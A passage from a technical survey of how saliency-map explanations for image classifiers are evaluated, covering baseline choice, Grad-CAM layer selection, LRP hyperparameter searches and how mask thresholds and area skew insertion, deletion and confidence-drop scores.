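Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The fill may create out-of-distribution inputs, which they consider especially likely in medical images, where the classifier detects subtle patterns that any replacement can distort. Alternatively, the classifier may rely on pixels that have no medical meaning, in which case the test would correctly measure what matters to the classifier, while the outline shows what matters to a doctor.

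Only the first reason counts against the test as a measure of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises a pneumothorax partly by a feature outside the lung, a faithful map should mark that feature, and a map confined to the outline should do badly.

The control map itself may be flawed. Removing everything outside the outline eliminates false marks there but doesn't restore missing marks inside it. A zero baseline gives little or no credit to dark pixels, which can be the ones that show disease in X-rays and pressure maps. Those pixels would then score near zero and rank with the tissue outside the outline. Marking every pixel inside the outline equally would have been a cleaner control.

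Another experiment in the same paper offers a way to distinguish between these explanations. Geiger and colleagues implanted a tumour-shaped object in half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the original of each altered scan is an exact counterfactual. As they moved the baseline from the original scan towards zeros, agreement with the implanted region gradually worsened, as their bound suggests. The same data would suit a deletion test, because filling the region with the original pixels restores a real scan. If the outline still produced a high curve, an unnatural fill could not be the reason.

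### Baselines for vision transformers

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines with their own method, ERIG, on the vision transformer EVA-02 and on ResNet101. ERIG follows a path from the baseline to the image in $K$ steps, and at each step it divides the change in output, $\delta f_k$, among the pixels according to their squared gradients:

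$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(g_{i,k}^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_{j,k}^2/\tau)}\;\delta f_k$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ on step $k$, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Half of the twelve baselines show the range of results:

| Baseline | Insertion, EVA-02 | Deletion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Deletion, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.5913 | 0.5373 | 0.4893 | 0.3270 |
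| Ones | 0.5872 | 0.5368 | 0.4917 | 0.3254 |
| Channel mean | 0.5906 | 0.5369 | 0.4899 | 0.3275 |
| Uniform noise | 0.6178 | 0.5491 | 0.4552 | 0.3293 |
| Blurred | 0.5798 | 0.5638 | 0.4775 | 0.3373 |
| Shuffled windows | 0.5490 | 0.6587 | 0.4245 | 0.3759 |

Changing one constant colour to another hardly affected the scores. This is plausible because the formula has no $x_i-x'_i$ term, so a black pixel can receive credit even when the baseline is black. But a pixel can also receive credit for a change it did not contribute to. In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the first pixel never changes along the path, and the second causes the whole rise of 0.4. With $\tau=3$, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, ERIG gives 0.22 to the first pixel and 0.18 to the second.

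Other baselines had larger effects, and the direction depended on the network and the test. Uniform noise improved EVA-02's insertion score by 0.027 but worsened its deletion score by 0.012, and on ResNet101 it worsened both. These shifts are larger than ERIG's lead over the next-best method on EVA-02 (0.004 for insertion and 0.005 for deletion). Myana and colleagues varied the baseline only for ERIG, so they can't conclude that their ranking of methods holds just because every method used the same baseline. Integrated Gradients, for example, does contain the difference term and may respond quite differently to a change of baseline.

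In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave different weights to six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two draws of random noise. For each baseline, they made a map and counted how many of the map's top pixels they had to hide to halve the class score. Baselines that needed fewer pixels got more weight. Across seven networks, the average deletion score fell from 0.0575 with equal weights to 0.0428 with the new weights. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.132 to 0.106.

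The weights are set with a masking test and the result is scored with one, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Weighting improved deletion scores by 27 per cent on average. Overlap with the objects' outlines, which the weighting doesn't use directly, also rose on every network, but by only 12 per cent on average. Weighting took 5.7 times as long as equal averaging.

In another experiment by Tran and colleagues, using several baselines helped more than weighting them. The experiment used IDGI, which also splits each change in output among the input features in proportion to their squared gradients. Its deletion score fell from 0.0695 with one baseline to 0.0526 with an equal average over six, and to 0.0501 with a weighted average. IDGI has no difference term either, so the gain from averaging can't come from fixing the blind spot in that term. Part of the gain could come from averaging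 six maps, which reduces noise in the gradients.

### Baselines for language models

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares a blurred image, zeros and random noise as the image baseline in a mask-search method for models that handle both images and text. It uses the blurred image by default. The search optimises the mask for deletion and insertion, the same tests that score it, so a baseline may score well mainly because the search and the tests replace pixels in similar ways.

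Some language models have a natural candidate for a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to predict words that have been replaced by a special mask symbol. The paper uses the vector for this symbol as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, because the model learned in training to treat it as "no information at this position". This choice is better founded than a vector of zeros, which may mean nothing to the model.

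Training a model to predict hidden words covers only the two ends of the path from the mask symbol to the real word, because each position holds either the symbol or a word. The paper describes the whole path as a series of states that occurred in training, but the points in between are blends of the two vectors, and Integrated Gradients takes most of its gradients there. A learned baseline therefore defines what "missing" means but does not ensure that the whole path resembles the training inputs.

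## Choice of layer and searches over many settings

Grad-CAM's main setting is the layer, which limits how fine the map can be and affects how closely it follows the class being explained. Grad-CAM has no baseline or sample count. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has many more settings because the user picks a rule and a constant for every layer. The best constant for one layer may depend on the constants in the others.

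### Why Grad-CAM usually reads the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM and chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between class information and spatial detail. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. This averaging can lose a lot of information, and how much depends on the layer.

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, it loses nothing. After that layer, the network only averages each feature map over its $Z$ positions and takes a weighted sum:

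$$f=\sum_k w_k\,\frac1Z\sum_u A^k(u)+b$$

The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so its average is also $w_k/Z$. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the numbers in its map add up to $f-b$.

A channel in an early layer responds to something simple, such as an edge, which can raise the class score in one place and lower it in another. Suppose an edge channel has four positions, with activation 1 on a goldfish's fin and on a fence, and 0 at the other two. The gradient of the goldfish score is 3 at the fin, −1 at the fence and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the channel's average gradient, $(3-1)/4=0.5$, so it gives the fin and the fence 0.5 each, even though the fence lowers the goldfish score. Layer-CAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, with negative gradients set to 0, so it gives the fin 3 and the fence 0.

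Selvaraju and colleagues saw the effect in real networks. For a photograph of a tiger cat, maps from shallower layers of VGG-16 were progressively less accurate at showing where the animal was. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last group of blocks marked the cat and the dog correctly, but maps from earlier groups did not.

### Grid size and image size

The last layer's drawback is its coarse grid. Suppose a classifier recognises a lamp post that is 20 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall in a 224×224 image. The post covers 2,000 pixels, or 4 per cent of the image. If the software enlarges the map without smoothing, the map can mark only whole grid cells, and the number of pixels needed to cover the post depends on how it lines up with the grid:

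| Grid | Pixels in each cell | Pixels needed to cover the post |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 32×32 = 1,024 | 4,096 to 10,240 |
| 14×14 | 16×16 = 256 | 3,584 to 6,144 |
| 28×28 | 8×8 = 64 | 2,496 to 3,584 |
| 56×56 | 4×4 = 16 | 2,000 to 2,496 |

On the 7×7 grid, a deletion test must hide 8 to 20 per cent of the image to remove the post. If the class probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 as the test hides these pixels, the deletion score is between 0.037 and 0.092. A map that marked only the post would score 0.018. The grid alone can raise the score by as much as 0.07, about twice the gap between the best and worst methods in Petsiuk and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison.

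Enlarging the map by nearest-neighbour interpolation gives all 1,024 pixels in a cell the same score, so the test needs an arbitrary rule to order them. Most software instead smooths the map as it enlarges it, usually by bilinear interpolation. Smoothing breaks the ties, but the resulting order comes from the values of neighbouring cells and adds no information about the image. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found negligible differences between bilinear and bicubic interpolation.

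### How scores change with the layer in convolutional networks

In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how the choice of layer affects faithfulness. They took maps from three depths of VGG-16, with grids of 14×14, 28×28 and 56×56. In one test, they kept the highest-scoring half of the pixels, blurred the rest and recorded the average percentage drop in the class probability. They also computed insertion and deletion scores with a blurred fill.

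| Method and grid | Confidence drop, % | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 14×14 | 44.5 | 0.439 | 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM, 28×28 | 72.9 | 0.300 | 0.191 |
| Grad-CAM, 56×56 | 83.8 | 0.233 | 0.169 |
| Layer-CAM, 14×14 | 24.3 | 0.566 | 0.100 |
| Layer-CAM, 28×28 | 27.3 | 0.541 | 0.093 |
| Layer-CAM, 56×56 | 30.8 | 0.513 | 0.085 |
| FG-Grad-CAM, 14×14 | 18.7 | 0.602 | 0.096 |
| FG-Grad-CAM, 28×28 | 19.6 | 0.592 | 0.095 |
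| FG-Grad-CAM, 56×56 | 19.7 | 0.586 | 0.093 |

Moving Grad-CAM to the finest of these grids nearly halved its insertion score. FG-Grad-CAM, which Qiu and colleagues propose, computes the channel weights at the last convolutional layer and then uses an LRP rule to pass the weighted values down to a finer grid. Its class information therefore comes from the same layer whatever the grid, and its scores hardly change. This suggests that ordinary Grad-CAM does badly in early layers because its weights carry little class information there, not because the grid is finer. The comparison does not fully separate these two explanations, because the LRP step also changes the map.

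The best layer for Layer-CAM depends on the test. Layer-CAM's insertion score and confidence drop were best on the coarsest grid, while its deletion score was best on the finest.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, found the same split with other methods. They ran the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift at many hidden layers. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline image and passes the differences back through the network. Their best results for ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet images, were:

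| Method | Best insertion | Grid | Best deletion | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.706 | 14×14 | 0.044 | 56×56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.683 | 7×7 | 0.052 | 56×56 |
| Gradient | 0.531 | 14×14 | 0.071 | 56×56 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer only | 0.684 | 7×7 | 0.147 | 7×7 |

All three methods that could use any layer scored best on insertion at a deeper layer than on deletion. This may be because a fine map can pick out scattered pixels whose removal disrupts the network, as Samek and colleagues suspected of Integrated Gradients, whereas insertion must restore enough connected detail for the network to recognise the object.

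The deletion test filled deleted pixels with the same grey that DeepLift and Integrated Gradients used as their baseline, which probably helped them against Grad-CAM. The best insertion scores also came from altered versions of the network or its gradient calculation. Herdt and colleagues made these changes because convolutions that move two pixels at a time treat neighbouring positions differently, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. In one version, they replaced these convolutions with smoother operations trained to approximate them. Averaged over layers and three ImageNet networks, this raised DeepLift's insertion score by 2 per cent but worsened its deletion score by 12 per cent. The depth of the best insertion layer may therefore be partly due to the smoothing.

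The best layer also depends on the network. On an adversarially robust ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored best on both tests when applied at the input rather than at a hidden layer. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that robust networks have steadier gradients.

Combining layers avoids choosing one but usually adds another setting. Winsor-CAM caps the largest layer-importance weights at a percentile that the user sets, then uses the weights to sum the Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. On DenseNet-121, it improved on Grad-CAM at the last layer, raising the insertion score from 0.623 to 0.656 and lowering the deletion score from 0.242 to 0.197. However, Wall and colleagues took the best of 11 percentiles for each image and measure, which gives Winsor-CAM an advantage over a method with one fixed map. Some other methods train a masking model to combine several layers.

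Even "the last convolutional layer" can be ambiguous. *CASE* (2025) reports that in DenseNet-201 fewer than 20 channels per class are active in the final convolutional layer, but nearly all are active in the normalization layer that follows it. This is largely because the final convolution produces only 32 channels, which the network joins to 1,888 channels from earlier layers before normalizing and classifying. A Grad-CAM map made at the final convolution leaves out the 1,888 earlier channels, so two researchers who both report using the "last layer" may have explained very different parts of the network.

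### Layer choice in vision transformers

A vision transformer has the same grid of patches at every depth. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and represents each one by a vector called a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the patches and is the only token the final classifier uses. To use Grad-CAM-style methods, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the class token, arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14×14 grid, and treats the entries of each vector as channels.

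The token grid is no finer in earlier layers, but the tokens' content differs between layers because each layer's attention mixes information between patches. A token in a late layer may hold information from a distant part of the image, although the saliency map still shows that information at the token's original position.

The final layer also has a problem that convolutional networks don't share. After the last attention step, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so the gradient at those tokens is zero. A weight averaged over them is then also zero, and the map is blank. Just before that step, the patch tokens still affect the class token and the gradient is usually not zero, so computing the map one operation earlier can make it usable.

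Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count six places in each layer where a user could read the features. The user can also compute the weights in two ways, from the patch tokens' gradients or from the class token's. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, these choices give 144 versions of Grad-CAM. On a photograph of a terrier, some versions marked the dog, others marked the background, and some final-layer maps were nearly blank. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. These are illustrations for a single image, so they don't show which version would score best on masked images.

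Published papers often don't specify which version of Grad-CAM they used. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on a paper that described one.

The choice of layer matters for comparisons between architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and concluded that the rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. They computed Grad-CAM at the final encoder block of every transformer and didn't try other layers, so they can't tell how much of Grad-CAM's weakness on some transformers comes from the layer rather than the architecture.

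*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tried to separate such causes. It compared Grad-CAM on convolutional networks with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, on a transformer. It also ran Grad-CAM and last-layer attention on the transformer. The results suggest that reading the attention directly and combining many layers both contributed substantially to rollout's advantage.

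### A search over 2,592 versions of LRP

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, searched LRP's settings systematically. They studied the $\gamma$ rule, which adds $\gamma$ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before sharing out a neuron's relevance. Suppose one input contributes 3 to a neuron, another contributes −1, and the neuron has a relevance of 2 to pass down:

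| $\gamma$ | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 2.06 | −0.06 |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With $\gamma=0$, the rule treats positive and negative contributions equally. As $\gamma$ grows, the influence of the negative ones shrinks toward zero. A larger value also makes the map more stable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, $\gamma=0$ gives relevances of 60 and −58, because the rule divides by their sum of 0.1. With $\gamma=1$, the relevances are 3.87 and −1.87.

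Pahde and colleagues split the layers of VGG-13 into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and the fully connected layers. They tried six values of $\gamma$ in each group (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10), which makes $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations. They ran each combination with and without merging the network's batch normalization layers, for a total of 2,592 settings.

A batch normalization layer rescales and shifts the outputs of the layer before it, using constants that stay fixed after training. The two steps can become one layer with adjusted weights:

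$$s\,(w^\top x+b-\mu)+t=(s\,w)^\top x+\big(s(b-\mu)+t\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the stored mean, $s$ the scale and $t$ the shift. The merged network has exactly the same outputs and the same gradients with respect to the input, but LRP can give a different map because it passes relevance through one layer at a time.

They judged the maps by five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What Pahde and colleagues computed | Better |
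|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Average fall in the class score as they blurred regions, highest-ranked first | Higher |
| Localization | How much of the top-ranked area, or of the total relevance, lies inside the object's outline or box | Higher |
| Robustness | Average change in the map after small changes to the image | Lower |
| Complexity | Sparseness, or how far the relevance is concentrated in a few pixels | Higher |
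| Randomization | Similarity to the map for another class chosen at random | Lower |

Only the first is a masked-input test. It works like a deletion test, but it measures the fall in the score, so a higher value is better.

The best value of $\gamma$ depended on both the layer group and the measure. Robustness depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the first three convolutions and hardly at all on $\gamma$ in the other groups. This is plausible because, close to the input, a small change to the image can shift the balance between contributions that nearly cancel, and a large $\gamma$ reduces this effect. Randomization depended most on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers, which combine the image's features into class scores. Merging batch normalization greatly changed which $\gamma$ was best for faithfulness in the early layers.

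The best overall combination differed between measures, but the best ones for faithfulness, localization and complexity all used a high $\gamma$ in the early layers, which made the maps less noisy. This supports the advice of Samek and colleagues to use the $\gamma$ rule in the lower layers. However, the evidence comes from one network, and localization and complexity don't test faithfulness.

### How averages hide interactions

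Pahde and colleagues plotted one curve for each layer group. Each point on a curve is the average score for one value of $\gamma$ in that group, taken over all 216 combinations of settings in the other three groups. The curve shows the average effect of a setting, but the effect of one setting may depend on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

Take two groups with two values of $\gamma$ each and suppose the faithfulness scores, where higher is better, are:

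| | Late $\gamma=0$ | Late $\gamma=10$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early $\gamma=0$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Early $\gamma=10$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | |

Changing either setting doubles or halves the score, but both averaged curves are flat and don't show this. A flat curve for robustness in the later layers could in principle hide similar effects.

Averages can also point to the wrong combination:

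| | Late $\gamma=0$ | Late $\gamma=10$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early $\gamma=0$ | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Early $\gamma=10$ | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.22 | |

Choosing the best average for each group gives $\gamma=0$ in both and a score of 0.30, the second-worst of the four. The best score, 0.42, needs a high early $\gamma$ and a low late one. The size of the interaction is

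$$I=S(10,10)-S(10,0)-S(0,10)+S(0,0)=0.10-0.42-0.34+0.30=-0.36$$

where $S$ is the score and the early value comes first. If the two settings acted independently, $I$ would be zero and the averages would lead to the best combination.

The same table shows why different study designs can disagree. Some studies, like that of Bansal and colleagues, change one setting and leave the rest at their defaults. If the default is 0 in both groups, raising the early $\gamma$ this way improves the score by 0.12. Averaged over both late values, the same change lowers the score by 0.06. Both results are correct, but the first applies only to users who keep the late default.

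Real LRP scores also show interactions between settings. Pahde and colleagues tested two ready-made sets of LRP rules on EfficientNet-B0. Merging batch normalization lowered the faithfulness of one set from 0.29 to 0.20 and raised that of the other from 0.28 to 0.30. The best of the four results uses merging, even though merging looks harmful on average, lowering the mean of the two sets from 0.285 to 0.25.

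A full grid provides the data needed to find interactions, and Pahde and colleagues used it to pick the best and worst combinations for their example maps. However, testing all combinations takes 1,296 runs per image, while changing one group at a time from a default would take 21. The researchers suggest random search or evolutionary algorithms to find good settings with less computation, but a search that concentrates on good settings may leave too few results elsewhere to measure the interactions.

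### When the best settings depend on the masking test

A search over settings can also give different answers when the test changes. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) varied two settings of a method for explaining video classifiers and tested them under two kinds of masking. The classifier, VideoMamba, reads the patches of a video in sequence and accumulates information in a running state. The method splits the final state into a contribution from each patch, then estimates how much each contribution adds to the class score.

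The first setting, $\kappa$, is the number of internal channels that READ keeps in each block of the network. The second, $\beta$, reduces the score of patches on which the blocks and channels disagree. READ multiplies each patch's total by

$$\left(\frac{|\text{sum of contributions}|}{\text{sum of their absolute values}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose one patch has contributions of 1 and 1, and another has 3 and −1. Both total 2, so the patches tie when $\beta=0$. The ratio is 1 for the first patch and 0.5 for the second, so with $\beta=2$ the first keeps its score of 2 and the second falls to 0.5. The exponent can therefore change the order in which a test removes patches.

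In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the removed patches with a mean colour, which they describe as the dataset's mean in one place and the clip's mean in another. In the other test, they cut the patches out of the sequence, so the network never processed them. They scored each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score, ranking whole frames, patches within each frame, or all patches in the video together.

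The table shows some results for 2,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions. Each number is the standardised difference between a configuration and the default of $\kappa=96$ and $\beta=2$, which measures the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty. Positive numbers favour the alternative.

| $\kappa$, $\beta$ | Mean fill: frames | Mean fill: patches in a frame | Mean fill: all patches | Cut out: frames | Cut out: patches in a frame | Cut out: all patches |
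|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96, 1 | +5.1 | +5.2 | +2.9 | +3.2 | −3.1 | −5.9 |
| 128, 1 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +3.5 | +3.7 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| 128, 2 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 768, 1 | +4.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +4.7 | −8.1 | −7.7 |
| 768, 2 | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −5.2 | −4.9 |

With 96 channels, lowering the exponent $\beta$ from 2 to 1 improved the ranking of patches within a frame when the test filled patches with the mean colour, but worsened it when the test cut them out. A researcher tuning READ to rank patches would therefore choose 1 with the first test and 2 with the second. For ranking whole frames, 1 was better under both tests. Using all 768 channels made little difference to patch rankings when the test filled patches, but clearly worsened them when it cut patches out.

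These clear differences may still be small. In another ablation in the same paper, on the Something-Something v2 videos, a fall from 0.390 to 0.384 gave a standardised difference of −4.5, because 2,000 clips were enough to distinguish even this small change from noise.

READ's settings also interact with each other. READ decides which channels to keep by measuring their effect on the class score along a chosen direction. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the classifier's own weights with a direction that better reflects the score's sensitivity, 19 per cent of the kept channels changed, so they tuned $\kappa$ and $\beta$ again for the new direction.

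They kept $\kappa=96$ and $\beta=2$ for every dataset because no alternative was better throughout. But across both datasets, $\beta=1$ with 96 channels was clearly better in eight of twelve comparisons and clearly worse in only two. That count depends on which tests the paper includes, since $\beta=1$ was better in all six comparisons that used the mean fill and both clear losses came from cutting patches out.

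## How thresholds and kept area turn a saliency map into a mask

A saliency map scores every pixel, but a keep test or a hide test needs a mask that specifies which pixels to cover. The rule that turns scores into a mask also sets the size of the marked area. Two methods can therefore get different test results because their masks differ in size, even if they rank the pixels equally well.

### Four rules applied to one map

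A fixed threshold keeps every pixel that scores at least a set value. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use 0.5 on maps that run from 0 to 1. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, compare each pixel's score $m_i$ with the map's own mean $\bar m$:

$$b_i=1\ \text{ if }\ m_i\ge\alpha\,\bar m,\qquad b_i=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

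They set $\alpha$ to 1. A percentage rule keeps the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 5 per cent in *CASE*. A soft mask has no threshold. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. With a black fill, a pixel with a rescaled score of 0.3 keeps 30 per cent of its brightness.

Take a map of ten pixels with scores of 1, 0.81, 0.49, 0.36, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. Taking the square root of every score gives 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, which brightens the faint pixels but leaves the order alone. The rules keep these shares of the image:

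| Rule | Original map | After square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Threshold at the map's mean | 40% | 50% |
| Top 10 per cent | 10% | 10% |
| Soft mask (average value) | 32% | 47% |

On the original map, the three binary masks range in size from one to four pixels. Only the percentage rule gives the same mask when the map's values are replaced by their square roots. A deletion curve would also stay the same.

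With rescaling, the pixels that a fixed threshold keeps depend on the highest score. If the top pixel had scored 2 instead of 1, rescaling would halve all the other scores, and the threshold of 0.5 would keep one pixel instead of two. A threshold set at the mean is less sensitive to the top score, but it would still keep three pixels instead of four.

With $\alpha=1$, the binary mask and the original map can have different averages, as they do here (0.40 and 0.32). Żołna and colleagues state that the two averages are the same, which is nearly true for maps whose values are almost all close to 0 or 1, as theirs were.

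### Why keep and hide tests both favour large masks

Suppose the classifier's output is a plain sum, and hiding pixel $i$ lowers it by $D_i$. For a mask that marks the set of pixels $M$,

$$f(x_{\text{keep}})=f(x_{\text{fill}})+\sum_{i\in M}D_i,\qquad f(x_{\text{hide}})=f(x)-\sum_{i\in M}D_i$$

where $x_{\text{fill}}$ is an image of pure fill. Adding any pixel with a positive $D_i$ improves both results. A mask that marks the whole image leaves the picture untouched in the keep test and removes everything in the hide test, so running both tests does not penalise size.

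A large mask can also contain more of the evidence than a small one made from a better saliency map. If the best 10 per cent of pixels hold 40 per cent of the evidence, a mask that marks a random half of the image contains more evidence on average (50 per cent) than a perfect map cut at 10 per cent.

Real networks behave similarly over part of the range. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, searched for the best mask at each of several fixed areas and blurred everything outside it. They compared only areas smaller than the first one whose class score matched the full image's. Within that range, a larger area never gave a lower score for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images. An image that first matched at the second-smallest area had only one area in the range, so it met this condition automatically. Beyond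 the range, a larger area can lower the score. On a photograph of a porcupine, a mask keeping about 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole image.

One remedy is to penalize the mask's area, as Meaningful Perturbation does with its $\lambda_1$ term. Fong and colleagues object that class score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different penalties. They instead find the best mask at each of several fixed areas and report the smallest area at which the class score reaches a target. Area is then a result, but the user still has to choose the target.

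Deletion and insertion curves cover every kept area, but they use only the order of the pixels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) raised every value in a map to the power 1/8, which made nearly the whole image look important. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71 because it depends only on pixel order. This is harmless if people use the map only to rank pixels, but it can be a problem if they look at the heatmap, which shows a very different explanation after the change.

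### Comparing methods at a single area

*CASE* compares six methods in the Grad-CAM family by hiding the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map and recording the fall in the class probability. Using the same percentage for every map removes the advantage of large masks. On ResNet-50, the average fall ranged only from 0.134 to 0.141, and none of the other five methods differed significantly from the proposed one. On VGG-19, the range was wider, from 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ to 0.154 for Layer-CAM.

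Five per cent of the area is only about two and a half cells of ResNet-50's coarse 7×7 grid, so the test mostly measures whether the methods agree on the two or three strongest cells. If the object fills half the picture, hiding so little of it may barely affect the classifier, whichever method chose the pixels.

The method that scores best when the test hides 5 per cent of the image may not be the best when it hides 20 per cent. If one map ranks a goldfish's eye first and background pixels next, while another ranks the whole body above the background, the first may score better at 5 per cent and worse at 20. Samek and colleagues' curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first and then levelled off, which suggests that such reversals can happen in practice.

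*CASE* also tests masks of 10 and 15 per cent, but only for its own method. Larger masks caused larger falls in probability, and mask size had far more effect than the method's main setting, the number of rival classes it contrasts with the predicted one. *CASE* tests the other five methods only at 5 per cent, so its results don't show whether the methods would rank differently with larger masks.

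### Confidence drop and increase

Papers on Grad-CAM variants often use soft masks instead. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced the two usual scores along with their method. If $y_j$ is the class probability for the full image $j$ and $o_j$ the probability after multiplying the image by its rescaled map, then

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\,y_j-o_j)}{y_j},\qquad \text{average increase}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[o_j>y_j]$$

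A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as a drop of 75 per cent. A lower average drop is better, and so is a higher average increase, which is the percentage of images whose probability rises. (Domeniconi and colleagues print the drop with $o_j$ in the denominator, which would make the same fall 300 per cent. This is probably a misprint.)

Both are keep tests with no control on area. To expose this, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner. Their results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images were:

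| Method | Average mask value, % | Average drop, % | Average increase, % | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.2 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 0.175 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 42.3 | 15.2 | 35.6 | 0.152 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.0 | 12.8 | 40.6 | 0.141 |
| Score-CAM | 42.1 | 8.6 | 46.0 | 0.133 |
| Fake-CAM | 100.0 | 0.4 | 47.5 | 0.381 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks in the study. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the best average increase on all six, but their table shows Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM's average increase is nearly 50% because changing a corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the probability, and average increase counts the direction of a change but not its size.

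Fake-CAM had poor deletion scores on every network. The survey *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) cites this work as showing that insertion and deletion are also easy to inflate, but the table doesn't support that for deletion. Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM outscored Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 0.357 to 0.196.

The real methods also differ in area. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ revealed twice as much of the image as Grad-CAM, probably because of how it treats gradients. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) shows that Grad-CAM++'s weights are nearly constant in practice, so its maps closely match those of Grad-CAM with all negative gradients set to zero. Without negative gradients, no feature map gets a negative weight, so feature maps can't cancel each other and the marked area tends to spread.

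Kept area doesn't fully explain these results. Grad-CAM++ also had the better deletion score, which depends only on pixel order. On VGG-16, Score-CAM revealed less of the image than Grad-CAM++ (20 against 26 per cent) and still had the smaller drop. Score-CAM multiplies the image by each feature map and weights the map by the classifier's confidence on the result. The test alters the image in almost the same way, which may give Score-CAM an advantage.

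### Adding a penalty for area

To stop Fake-CAM from winning, Poppi and colleagues combined three quantities in a score called ADCC:

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the average mask value, and coherency measures how similar the masked image's saliency map is to the original image's map. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

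Domeniconi and colleagues got around this penalty with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map merely dims the picture, and a classifier can often still recognise it. If coherency is 1 and the average drop is 10 per cent, then

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(1+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{-1}\approx0.73$$

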